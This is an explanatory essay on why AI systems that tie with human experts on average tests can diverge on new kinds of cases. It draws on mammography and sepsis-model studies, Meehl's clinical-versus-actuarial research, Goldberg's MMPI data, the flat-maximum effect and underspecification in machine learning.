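# When AI Systems That Match Human Experts by a Different Process Fail on New Kinds of Cases

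## What does it mean to match experts by a different process?

Experts in many fields make predictions from incomplete information. A doctor judges whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour, and a parole board judges whether a prisoner will offend again. Since the 1920s, researchers have compared such predictions with those of fixed rules derived from past records, and computer programs that learn from data now produce many of these rules. Some of these artificial intelligence (AI) systems score as well as specialists on the same test. They reach their answers differently, and an equal score on one test does not show how well either will perform on different kinds of cases.

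Breast screening is one example. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham led a study in which 552 people who read mammograms (breast X-rays) for the UK's screening programme, 315 of them radiologists, and a commercial image classifier (a program that sorts images into categories) assessed the same 120 examinations. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* (2023), the readers had an average sensitivity of 90% (the share of cancers they caught) and an average specificity of 76% (the share of cancer-free breasts they correctly passed). The program scored 91% and 77%.

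Another hospital can infer little from those numbers alone about how well the program would work there. The test came from a quality-assurance scheme that picks difficult examinations, and 29% of the breasts in it had cancer, whereas ordinary screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred. The program gives each breast a score, and the tie also depends on the threshold chosen, above which a woman is called back for more tests (a recall). The developer recommends a threshold of 10.38. Chen's team also marked the thresholds at which the program would equal the average reader's sensitivity or specificity, and both are near 3. One tumour in the test counted as found at a threshold of 2.91 but as missed at 3.06.

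A much larger project tested a different program, Google's, first on stored images and then in working clinics. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran it on the mammograms of 115,973 women at five UK screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. It caught more cancers than the first of the two people who read each mammogram, at nearly the same specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). In the winter of 2023–24, about eight years after most of those mammograms were taken, the team ran it again at two of the same five services, without affecting anyone's care. It would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

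### What an equal score measures

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared doctors' and counsellors' predictions with statistical ones. Clinical judgment, in his sense, is a prediction or diagnosis that a person reaches by combining the information in their head, so a parole officer exercises it as much as a physician does. Actuarial prediction, also called statistical prediction, comes from a fixed rule derived from recorded outcomes. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates Meehl's question for machine learning and classes present-day AI as actuarial. The paper also separates actuarial rules from the wider class of mechanical ones. For example, an income limit for a tax credit is mechanical, since a computer can apply it, but it was not derived from past outcomes.

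A cue is any information about a case that a person or system can use to predict the outcome, such as a fever, a prior conviction, or a bright speck on a mammogram. The process is the set of cues the person or system uses and the method of combining them. Parity means a system and human experts have equal average scores on the same test cases.

The average in that definition carries most of the weight. Recht writes it as

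average score = (1/N) × Σ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

where N is the number of cases, pᵢ the prediction for case i, yᵢ what really happened, and S the points for that combination. No term in the sum depends on how anyone arrived at pᵢ, so two quite different processes can produce the same total. Nor does any term refer to a case outside the N. Each kind of case counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the test, and a kind that makes up one case in a thousand barely moves the result, however badly one side handles it. Parity is therefore a fact about one set of cases. To extend it to another set, one needs a reason to think that the two sets are alike in the respects that matter to both processes.

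### How the cases can change

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases people built or tested a predictor on and the cases they later use it on. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, express it as a difference between two joint distributions, P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X is the image and Y the diagnosis. The distributions can differ in several ways, with different consequences for a tie between a predictor and experts.

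The mix of cases may change. In the Google study, about one woman in seven was attending for the first time. Among these women, the program recalled 7.1% and the first readers 11.8%. Among women who had come before, the overall figures imply that the program recalled more than the readers did, about 6.4% against 4.5%. This is probably because human readers compare a new mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which they can't do at a first visit, while the program always uses only the four current images. The program's recall rate would therefore compare differently with the readers' at a clinic with many first-time attenders than at one with few, even if neither the program nor the readers had changed.

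The condition a program looks for may become more or less common. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes an emergency department where a program and the emergency physicians each found 87.5% of fractures. The same program's all-clears for collapsed lung were right 99.7% of the time, but only 4 of the 346 patients had a collapsed lung, and the program missed one of them. If one patient in five had the condition, as might happen in a unit for severe injuries, and the program still missed a quarter of those cases, at least about 6% of its all-clears would be wrong.

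In other cases the relation between a cue and the outcome changes. The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems, a maker of medical-records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the failure to COVID-19, which changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis from what it had been in the data used to build the model.

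Measuring equipment changes too, often without anyone thinking of it as a change in the patients' data. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) covers 498 UK systems. They included seven machine models, and each model ran between two and seven versions of the workstation software. The audit also cites a study in which an AI system began to recall about four times as many women after an upgrade to the image-processing software. The upgrade changed the sharpness of the images so slightly that people could hardly see it. Kelly and colleagues found a smaller difference between machines from one manufacturer, with their program recalling 10.9% of women on a newer machine and 6.3% on an older one.

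Finally, a novel case is one of a kind that is absent or very rare in the data used to build or test a predictor. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated influenza levels in the United States, completely missed the H1N1 swine flu pandemic. In their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues point to its heavy reliance on the usual seasonal pattern, which this pandemic did not follow. Humans do not necessarily do better on novel cases, however. Recht notes that if new outcomes do not resemble past experience at all, the clinician and the actuary are both stuck.

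Some of these changes are easier to correct for than others. According to Castro and colleagues, a well-fitted model can carry over to a new mix of patients in some tasks, provided its training data covered the variety it will face. If the new frequency of a disease is known, statisticians can reweight the model to match. Engineers can partly harmonise images from different scanners. A change in how a disease appears in the body is much harder to correct for, because any correction requires strong assumptions about what changed. There is no guarantee that a model will handle kinds of variation missing from its training data.

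Hospitals usually differ in more than one way. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that every model tested performed worse when moved between institutions. In the original hospital's test set, 36 of 78 masses were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at a second hospital, where patients were younger, and 447 of 449 in a third collection, where patients were older. Because age and the proportion of malignant masses changed together, we can't tell from a lower score at the new site alone which change caused it.

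### Three meanings of "fails differently"

Saying that an AI system fails differently from experts can mean that its accuracy falls further than theirs, that it gets different cases wrong, or that its errors are harder to notice or recur in many places at once. Each of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

To show that a system's accuracy falls more than experts' does on new cases, researchers need scores for both the system and the experts on both the old and the new cases. Studies usually report at most the system's two scores. External validation, or testing a predictor on cases from a place, time or population other than the one it was built on, is uncommon. *Radiomics-Based AI Model to Assist Clinicians in Intracranial Hemorrhage Diagnosis* reports that 6% to 13% of AI papers in medical imaging include it. The accuracy of that study's model, which identifies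 the cause of bleeding in the brain, dropped from 0.79 to 0.65 on outside data, and the paper cites a review in which 81% of studies recorded some decline. Such results are good evidence that systems lose accuracy on outside data, but weak evidence that they lose more than experts do, since the outside cases may have been harder for everyone.

The Google trial comes closer, because it has human figures from both periods. The readers' recall rates stayed low while the program's rose to two or three times theirs. The program still ranked women by risk as well as before. The area under its curve, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen normal case, was 0.98 in both periods. The old recall threshold no longer suited the new scores. When the team raised it, the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10% at the two services, still above the readers'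 4.7% at each. The program therefore got worse if judged by its recall decisions, which are what patients experience, but not if judged by its ranking.

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a system and an expert make errors on different cases, so we need a case-by-case record of who was right. If each gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, they might share all ten errors or none, and by chance they would share about one. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of the two human readers with the program. The new pairing missed 40 cancers that two humans had found and found 231 that two humans had missed, so the replacement changed which cancers were detected. But two radiologists also disagree with each other, so the overlap between the program's errors and an expert's should be compared with the overlap between two experts' errors. The study also used stored images from ordinary screening, and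 on its own it does not show that the program would do worse than people on unfamiliar images.

Only systems in use, or realistic simulations of use, can show how visible an error is and how widely it repeats. At Michigan, nurses complained about surplus alerts because the alerts interrupted their work, but a missed cancer causes no such interruption. Kelly and colleagues had to rely on the recall rate because the women's later diagnoses were not yet available. Two services found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women in about two months, so a modest drop in sensitivity would be very hard to detect. In the simulations in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, poorer images and patients with additional illnesses cut performance considerably. Clinics may not routinely assess these features, so a change in them could go unnoticed.

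Hospitals that run the same software can acquire the same fault together, whereas one radiologist's bad habit affects that radiologist's patients. The difference is one of degree, since experts who trained alike may also share blind spots. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed the Epic sepsis model through the first weeks of COVID-19. Between three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first case, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The model's behaviour thus changed across many hospitals within weeks, but the study did not measure accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether errors increased. The cancellation of routine operations had left the wards with sicker patients, some of whom may well have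 warranted an alert.

### Why the older research bears on AI

Meehl and his successors spent decades giving clinicians and formulas the same cases and the same information, then counting how often each was right. The formulas usually equalled or beat the clinicians on average. Researchers also had to work out what the averages hid, when a person has good reason to depart from a rule, and whether people who do so improve the results. The study of AI now requires the same kind of comparison, and the same questions apply.

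The likeness is weakest when it comes to predicting which cases will go wrong. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted success on parole from 21 factors, such as age and work history, by scoring each one 0 or 1 and adding up the scores. Anyone could read the list, see how much each item counted and name a relevant fact that it left out. Google's program takes four images of at least 3,000 by 2,000 pixels each, or some 24 million values per woman. Its developers can print out the numerical weights it applies to these values, but the weights don't explain a decision. Mackenzie and colleagues observe that, with AI software for mammography in general, nobody knows which features of an image influence the result. Researchers therefore have to run experiments to find out what such a program leaves out.

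## What did decades of comparing experts with formulas find?

In a fair contest, as Meehl defined it, clinicians and formulas get the same cases and the same data. The data can include interviews and nurses' impressions as well as test scores, because Meehl was asking how best to combine information, regardless of who gathered it. The formula must also be tested on new cases, because a formula fitted to one group of people partly reflects chance features of that group and will predict less well for anyone else. Finally, the question must have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. Recht notes that Meehl thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

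Researchers often broke the condition about equal data. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that in most studies the clinicians had all the data the formula used and more, and that no study gave the formula more data than the clinicians.

### The early contests

Burgess published his parole tally in 1928, and Grove and Meehl know of no earlier comparison of experts with formulas. The tally covered 3,000 offenders from three Illinois prisons. Burgess chose his 21 factors in advance and weighted them equally, so he had little room to fit the rule to chance patterns in the data. According to Recht, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

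The tally's margin over the prison psychiatrists was narrower. According to Recht's figures, the tally's predictions of success were right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for two psychiatrists. Its predictions of failure were right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl instead describe three psychiatrists, and report that they were slightly better than the tally on successes and far worse on failures. The psychiatrists also made no prediction for a sizable share of the men, whereas the tally gave one for everyone.

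In other studies, the experts had more information than the formula. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had both numbers, several further tests, an eight-page personal form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

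A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia is more unusual, because its formula used the kind of impressions that psychiatrists form. Wittman, who wrote the study, listed 30 items, some as interpretive as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character, and used judgment, based on earlier research, to weight them. Grove and Meehl's figures imply that the scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the right outcome category, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff. The staff probably had an advantage, since a staff meeting also judged how each treatment had turned out.

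When Meehl published his book in 1954, he had about 20 studies comparing clinicians with formulas. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, after correction of a statistical error in the one study he had credited to the clinicians. In a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, he counted 27 studies. The formula was clearly better in 17 and about equal to the clinicians in the other 10.

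### Goldberg's 861 profiles

Meehl also collected the data for the most informative study of how well a formula works when it is moved from one place to another. He gathered the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each profile gave a patient's scores on 11 scales of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire. Staff there had diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate each profile, without meeting the patient, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

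The task seemed to suit human experts. According to the lore of the test, the two kinds of patient differed in the overall pattern of their scores, which a formula that simply added up scales should miss. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tried a great many formulas on these data, and the best was a sum:

L + Pa + Sc − Hy − Pt

The rule adds the scores for defensive answering, paranoia and schizophrenia, then subtracts those for hysteria and psychasthenia (roughly, anxiety and obsessive worry). Goldberg reported in 1965 that the average judge classified 62% of the patients correctly, while the rule classified 70% correctly.

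In a 1989 article in *Science*, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl describe how judges trained on 300 more profiles, each with the correct diagnosis on the back. After about 4,000 practice judgments, none of the judges had reached the rule's 70% accuracy.

*Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) reports the results for each clinic as correlations between the predictions and the clinic's diagnoses, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In some clinics, the staff had the patient's MMPI results when they made the diagnosis, so their diagnosis might reflect the same habits of reading the test that the judges had.

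| Clinic | Patients | Staff had the MMPI results | Average judge | Best judge at that clinic | Five-scale rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | Unknown | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| B | 77 | No | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| C | 103 | Yes | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| D | 42 | No | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| E | 181 | No | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| F | 166 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| G | 200 | Yes | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
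| All | 861 | | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

The rule beat the average judge at six of the seven clinics. Even its worst result, 0.27 at clinic E, was higher than the average judge's result at five of the clinics. The best judge beat the rule at clinics A, C and E, but the best judge varied by clinic, and nobody could have picked the right one beforehand. The rule's lead over the average judge was largest at clinics B and D, where staff had made their diagnoses without seeing the test, so its success did not depend on staff having used the test to make their diagnoses.

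The rule had not been tuned to these patients either. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, followed Goldberg's procedure of fitting the five scales to a separate group of 402 patients and applying the result to the 861. The correlation was 0.44, and it was 0.41 when Ganzach reversed the two groups.

This is fairly strong evidence against assuming that a predictor must be fragile because it works differently from an expert. Adding five scale scores is very different from reading a profile for its pattern, yet the addition generalized better. It still lost some accuracy. At clinic E, a formula fitted to that clinic's own patients, using all 11 scales, correlated 0.55 with the diagnoses, about twice the figure for the five-scale rule. Fitting 11 weights to 181 patients inflates the correlation somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the whole gap, so the scales seem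 to have been related to the diagnosis differently at that clinic. The judges also did poorly there.

The clinicians were partly right to believe in patterns. Ganzach looked at the part of the judges' ratings that no weighted sum could reproduce, and found that judges gave extra weight to profiles with one very high psychotic score among lower ones. This made sense because a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis. Adding this rule and a similar one for the neurotic scales raised the formula's correlation from 0.44 to 0.46 on the 861 patients, and from 0.41 to 0.45 on the others. The experts knew something that the formula lacked, but it improved accuracy only slightly, and they lost more accuracy in other parts of their judgments.

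### Why a copy of a judge can beat the judge

Goldberg's 1970 paper attributes much of that loss to the judges' inconsistency. For each of the 29 judges, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scales to the judge's own ratings, without using the true diagnoses. This model of the judge reproduced the judge's opinions about which scales matter, including any mistaken ones. For 25 of the 29 judges, the model predicted the diagnoses better than the judge did. When Goldberg fitted the models on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the judges in 72% of the comparisons.

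An equation that Goldberg took from earlier work on judgment shows how this can happen:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scales predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two sums. C is the correlation between the parts of the diagnosis and of the ratings that the sums leave unexplained, so it captures any valid use of patterns. The model of the judge is perfectly consistent and ignores patterns, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ.

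For the average judge, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The second half of the equation, the judge's feel for patterns, contributes about 0.05, which the model lacks. But the judge's departures from a steady policy reduce the first half from about 0.31 to 0.24, and the model avoids that loss of 0.07. People get tired or distracted and rate the same profile differently on different days, which can only lower their accuracy.

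A model of a judge can also do worse than the judge. At clinic E, the average judge's ratings correlated 0.20 with the diagnoses and the average model's only 0.13, so the part of the judgment that a weighted sum discards was useful there. Modelling also did not help when Goldberg pooled the judges, because averaging had already cancelled most of the random error. The average of all 29 judges' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, and a model of that average correlated 0.33.

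In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each. Luchins (2012) recounts in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* that the overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long the patients lived, but an equation that combined the features the same pathologists had recorded did predict survival. The pathologists were good at identifying the features that mattered, and the equation depended on this skill, but they were bad at combining those features into an overall rating.

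### Three reviews of the evidence

Grove and Meehl's article summarises a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of results) of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a study for one side only if the difference was large enough to matter in practice, equivalent to the gap between hit rates of 60% and 50%. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly ties and 8 favoured the clinicians. Grove and four colleagues published the full version in 2000, with almost the same split. The clinicians' experience and training made little difference to the results.

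The authors had hoped to find areas where clinicians do better, but the eight exceptions had no obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the extra information that clinicians often had. That is plausible for eight results out of 136, but it is an explanation made after seeing the results. The extra information could also explain some of the 64 ties, in which case formulas would have outperformed clinicians more often if both had used the same data.

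In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. In their most stringent set of studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. According to Recht, 52% of the 48 comparisons in that set favoured the statistical method, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

The most recent of the three is much less favourable to formulas. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians' forecasts of patient outcomes with those of statistical models. Their main measure was discrimination, or how well a forecaster ranks patients by risk. The median area under the curve was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians. Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the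 models and 35 favoured the clinicians.

The eight exceptions in the 1996 count were not concentrated among physicians, so it would be too simple to say that doctors are better judges than psychologists. The measure probably explains part of the difference. Discrimination depends only on the order in which a forecaster ranks patients. A doctor who doubles every patient's estimated risk keeps that order intact, but will misclassify many patients once someone has to act on the estimates, and would score worse in a study that counts correct predictions. Calibration measures this kind of error by checking, for example, whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Only four of the studies compared doctors and models on calibration, and the models did better.

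Differences in information may also matter. Doctors on a ward can usually see and question the patient, while many medical scores use a handful of recorded items. Doctors also learn from formulas. Luchins describes an attempt to help trainee family doctors decide which patients with suspected heart attacks to send to a coronary care unit. The trainees had been sending 90% of these patients there. The researchers planned to give them a card with a seven-item scoring formula, take it away, and compare their decisions. The decisions improved before the cards arrived, when the trainees had only heard about the formula, and stayed good after the cards were gone. The trainees had learned which cues to look at. If this is common, many present-day doctors already know the useful part of the formula, and comparisons between the two will tend towards a tie.

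The evidence is also weak. Colunga-Lozano and colleagues rated 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias. They counted a difference as a tie if it wasn't statistically significant, but in a small study even quite a large difference can fail to reach significance. The 2024 review is a good reason to doubt that formulas usually rank patients better than doctors do, but it doesn't overturn the older results on combining the same data.

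### Recht's averaging argument

Recht thinks the general pattern should surprise nobody, because the way researchers keep score nearly guarantees it. His argument begins with a rule of the contest. If a prediction may depend only on the recorded data, then everyone with the same record must get the same prediction. The average score can therefore be rearranged by groups of people with identical records:

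average score = Σₓ (nₓ/N) × [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

Here x is a record, nₓ is the number of people who have it, pₓ is the prediction they all receive, and qₓ is the share of them who had the outcome (y = 1). Since qₓ captures everything about the people in a group that can affect the score, the best prediction for the group depends only on qₓ and the scoring method.

Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them will relapse. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of relapse and y is 1 if the patient relapses and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Forecasting 30% for every patient gives an average score of 0.21, the best that any single number can achieve. Forecasting 50% for everyone gives 0.25. A clinician who predicts with certainty that 30 particular patients will relapse and the other 70 won't, with nothing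 in the record to tell them apart, can expect an average score of 0.42.

People do make this mistake. Luchins cites experiments in which a red light came on at random 60% of the time and a green one 40%. Always guessing red would be right 60% of the time, but the subjects tried to predict each light. They guessed red about 60% of the time and were right only 52% of the time.

Nobody knows next year's outcome rates, so forecasters use the rates from past cases. A formula built from past records does this, and a clinician with the same data can at best equal it.

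The mathematics proves that a best rule exists for a given population, but not that any actual formula comes close to it. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow 2,097,152 different records, and he had 3,000 parolees, so he could not have calculated the outcome rate for most records. He had to assume that each factor counts the same whatever the others are. Recht himself lists ways to build a bad formula, such as using too few features or too many. It is an empirical finding that crude formulas still beat experts, and the inconsistency of Goldberg's judges explains it better than the averaging argument does.

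The argument also holds only when the clinician has no information beyond the record. In Meehl's best-known example, a table gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the movies on Friday, but the clinician knows that the professor has just broken his leg. Meehl replied that one should count how often clinicians turn out to be right when they make such exceptions.

Most importantly for novel cases, the past rates must still apply. If they changed completely, neither the clinician nor the actuary could predict well, but a partial change is more common and its effect is harder to judge. Recht's answer is that any warning of new rates that reaches the clinician must also go to the actuary, which keeps the comparison fair in principle. In a hospital, however, someone has to notice the change, quantify it and alter the formula. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems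 for this reason, whereas medical risk scores, Recht writes, can stay the same for decades even though they stop working well within years. The argument does not show whether an outdated formula or an experienced clinician loses more accuracy before the formula is updated.

### Cases from outside the sample

These comparisons provide little evidence about how formulas perform on new kinds of cases. Meehl called for testing formulas on fresh cases to guard against formulas that merely fit the data they were built on, but a fresh case can still come from the same clinic. Grove and Meehl compared results by field, by the clinicians' experience and training, and by type of formula, but they report no comparison by how much the test cases differed from those used to build the formula.

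Luchins, a psychiatrist, similarly complains that the studies tested single decisions with a few options, taken out of their clinical setting. In practice, he argues, the greater problem is often knowing when there is a decision to make and what the options are. Meehl had restricted his claim to questions with a short list of answers, so Luchins's complaint is more a reminder of how much that claim leaves out than a refutation of it.

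Even Goldberg's study, which applied a formula across seven clinics, stayed within such limits. All the patients had taken the same questionnaire, and the clinics had diagnosed each of them as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Meehl had told the judges that every patient was one or the other. A patient whose symptoms came from a brain tumour would still have had scores on the five scales, and the rule would have put that patient in one of the two groups. A psychologist might or might not have noticed that something was wrong with the profile. The study could not test this, because the 861 patients included no such cases.

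## How can two different processes tie and then part?

A small invented example can show how a tie between an expert and a machine comes about and what ends it.

Suppose half the patients at a hospital have a lung disease. An expert judges each X-ray by whether a shadow has a sharp edge, which gives the right answer for 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones. A machine uses the brightness of the surrounding tissue and is also right in 80% of cases. Its errors are independent of the expert's, so it is no more likely to be wrong about a patient the expert misjudged than about any other patient.

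Both score 80%. They are both right about 64% of patients (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong about 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they disagree about the other 32%.

Now the expert and the machine both move to three other hospitals, without changing how they work.

| Hospital | Expert right | Machine right | They disagree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 32% | 94% |
| A: brightness uninformative | 80% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
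| B: blurry images | 60% | 80% | 44% | 86% |
| C: only 10% of patients ill | 80% | 80% | 32% | 94% |

At hospital A, the X-ray equipment adjusts every image to the same brightness. The machine's cue no longer carries any information, so the machine is right half the time, while the expert does as well as before. The machine also becomes useless as a second opinion. At the original hospital, when the two agreed, they were right 94% of the time. At hospital A, they are right 80% of the time when they agree, which is no better than the expert alone.

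Hospital B has older equipment that blurs the edges of shadows but leaves brightness unchanged. Here the expert drops to 60% and the machine stays at 80%.

Hospital C runs a screening clinic. Of every 1,000 patients, 100 are ill, and the expert and the machine each flag 80 of them. Each also flags 180 of the 900 healthy patients. A positive result from either is right only 31% of the time (80 out of 260), compared with 80% at the original hospital. Both are still 80% accurate, so they still tie, but calling every patient healthy would now be 90% accurate.

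The expert and the machine still tie at hospital C only because they make the same mix of errors. Suppose instead that the expert caught 70% of ill patients and cleared 90% of healthy ones, while the machine caught 90% and cleared 70%. Where half the patients are ill, both would score 80%. At hospital C, the expert would score 88% and the machine 72%, even though neither cue had changed.

### Why ties are common

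The example assumes a tie, but real predictors often tie too, partly for a mathematical reason. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes how he and a colleague tested how much the weights in a formula matter. They took five data sets, including Goldberg's, and put all the cues on a common scale. They fixed the sign of each cue (whether a higher value pointed towards or away from the outcome), then drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each data set. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the correlations between predictions and outcomes. The last column shows how regression, which picks the weights that best fit past cases, did on new cases.

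| Task | Average judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

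Random weights did at least as well as the average judge in every row. Equal weights beat regression on new cases everywhere except in Goldberg's data, where regression had ample data, with 861 patients and only 11 scales. Dawes estimates that regression needs 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights are worth using. The pattern is consistent, though some of the figures are shaky. The 0.19 for the admissions committee, for example, comes from only 23 students.

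This pattern is usually called the flat maximum: near the best set of weights, accuracy barely changes as the weights move. For example, two formulas might combine cues X and Y, measured on the same scale, as 2X + Y and X + 2Y. If the cues are uncorrelated, the formulas' predictions still correlate at 0.80, even though each formula gives double weight to a different cue. The correlation between predictions rises to 0.93 if the cues correlate at 0.5, and to 0.99 if they correlate at 0.9.

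Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, calculated how much accuracy a formula loses by using equal weights instead of the best ones. If the cues are uncorrelated and all variables are standardized, giving a cue the weight a instead of its best weight β reduces the share of the outcome's variance that the formula explains by (β − a)². Suppose the best weights can fall anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 and the formula uses 0.5 for every cue. For k cues, Wainer puts the expected loss below k/96. The proof drops a factor of two, and the correct figure is k/48, but that is still only about 6% of the variance for three cues.

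The result holds only if every cue has the right sign, and it can fail when cues are strongly negatively correlated. The maximum is also not always flat. In Goldberg's data, equal weights reached 0.34 when 0.46 was possible.

*The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) presents the effect as useful because, if many models predict about equally well, an organisation can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use. That is sensible as long as the cues stay correlated. Suppose the expert uses 2X + Y and the machine uses X + 2Y, the cues correlate 0.9 with each other, and each correlates 0.6 with the outcome. Both formulas then correlate 0.61 with the outcome, and their predictions are almost identical. At a new hospital, Y no longer correlates with X or the outcome, while X still correlates 0.6 with the outcome. The expert's formula now correlates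 0.54 with the outcome, only slightly less than before, but the machine's correlates 0.27.

This case is more worrying than the first example, where the expert and the machine disagreed on a third of patients at the original hospital, so anyone who compared their answers would have known that they worked differently. When cues are highly correlated, two predictors can give nearly the same answer to every case in the test and still disagree on later cases where the cues are no longer correlated.

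### Underspecification in machine learning

Machine-learning programs have many more adjustable weights than Goldberg's formulas had, so they can reach the same score in many more ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020; journal version 2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data (cases from the same source that the developers kept back for testing). They argue that the choice among these predictors is arbitrary but can matter a great deal on other data.

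An epidemic is the simplest illustration. A standard model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early case counts grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so we can estimate that difference from them, but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so both fit the early counts. But in the model, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair, and less than 5% with the second.

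A genetics experiment by D'Amour and colleagues comes closest to the flat maximum. They built 1,000 formulas that predicted eye pressure from people's genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so each formula used one variant from each cluster, and for most formulas the researchers chose these variants at random. All the formulas did about equally well on British people. Their accuracy varied far more on people whom the study classed as "non-British", and a formula's result on the British test only weakly predicted its result on the other group (a rank correlation of 0.135).

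The same team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, changing only the random numbers that start the training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from their training than on the standard test.

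Copies of a language model can rely on a cue to different degrees even when their accuracy is nearly the same. Copies of BERT, an early language model, identified which person a pronoun referred to with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy. But the correlation between each copy's choices and the actual share of women in each occupation, which was irrelevant to the right answer, ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

Underspecification explains why the copies differ, but it does not explain most of the drop in accuracy. All 50 image classifiers fell from about 76% to about 20% on pixelated pictures, and the differences between them were small by comparison. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from failures in which training favours a shortcut, a cue that predicts the outcome in the test data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn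 around suspicious spots. Because the ink helped on those images, training would push every copy towards using it.

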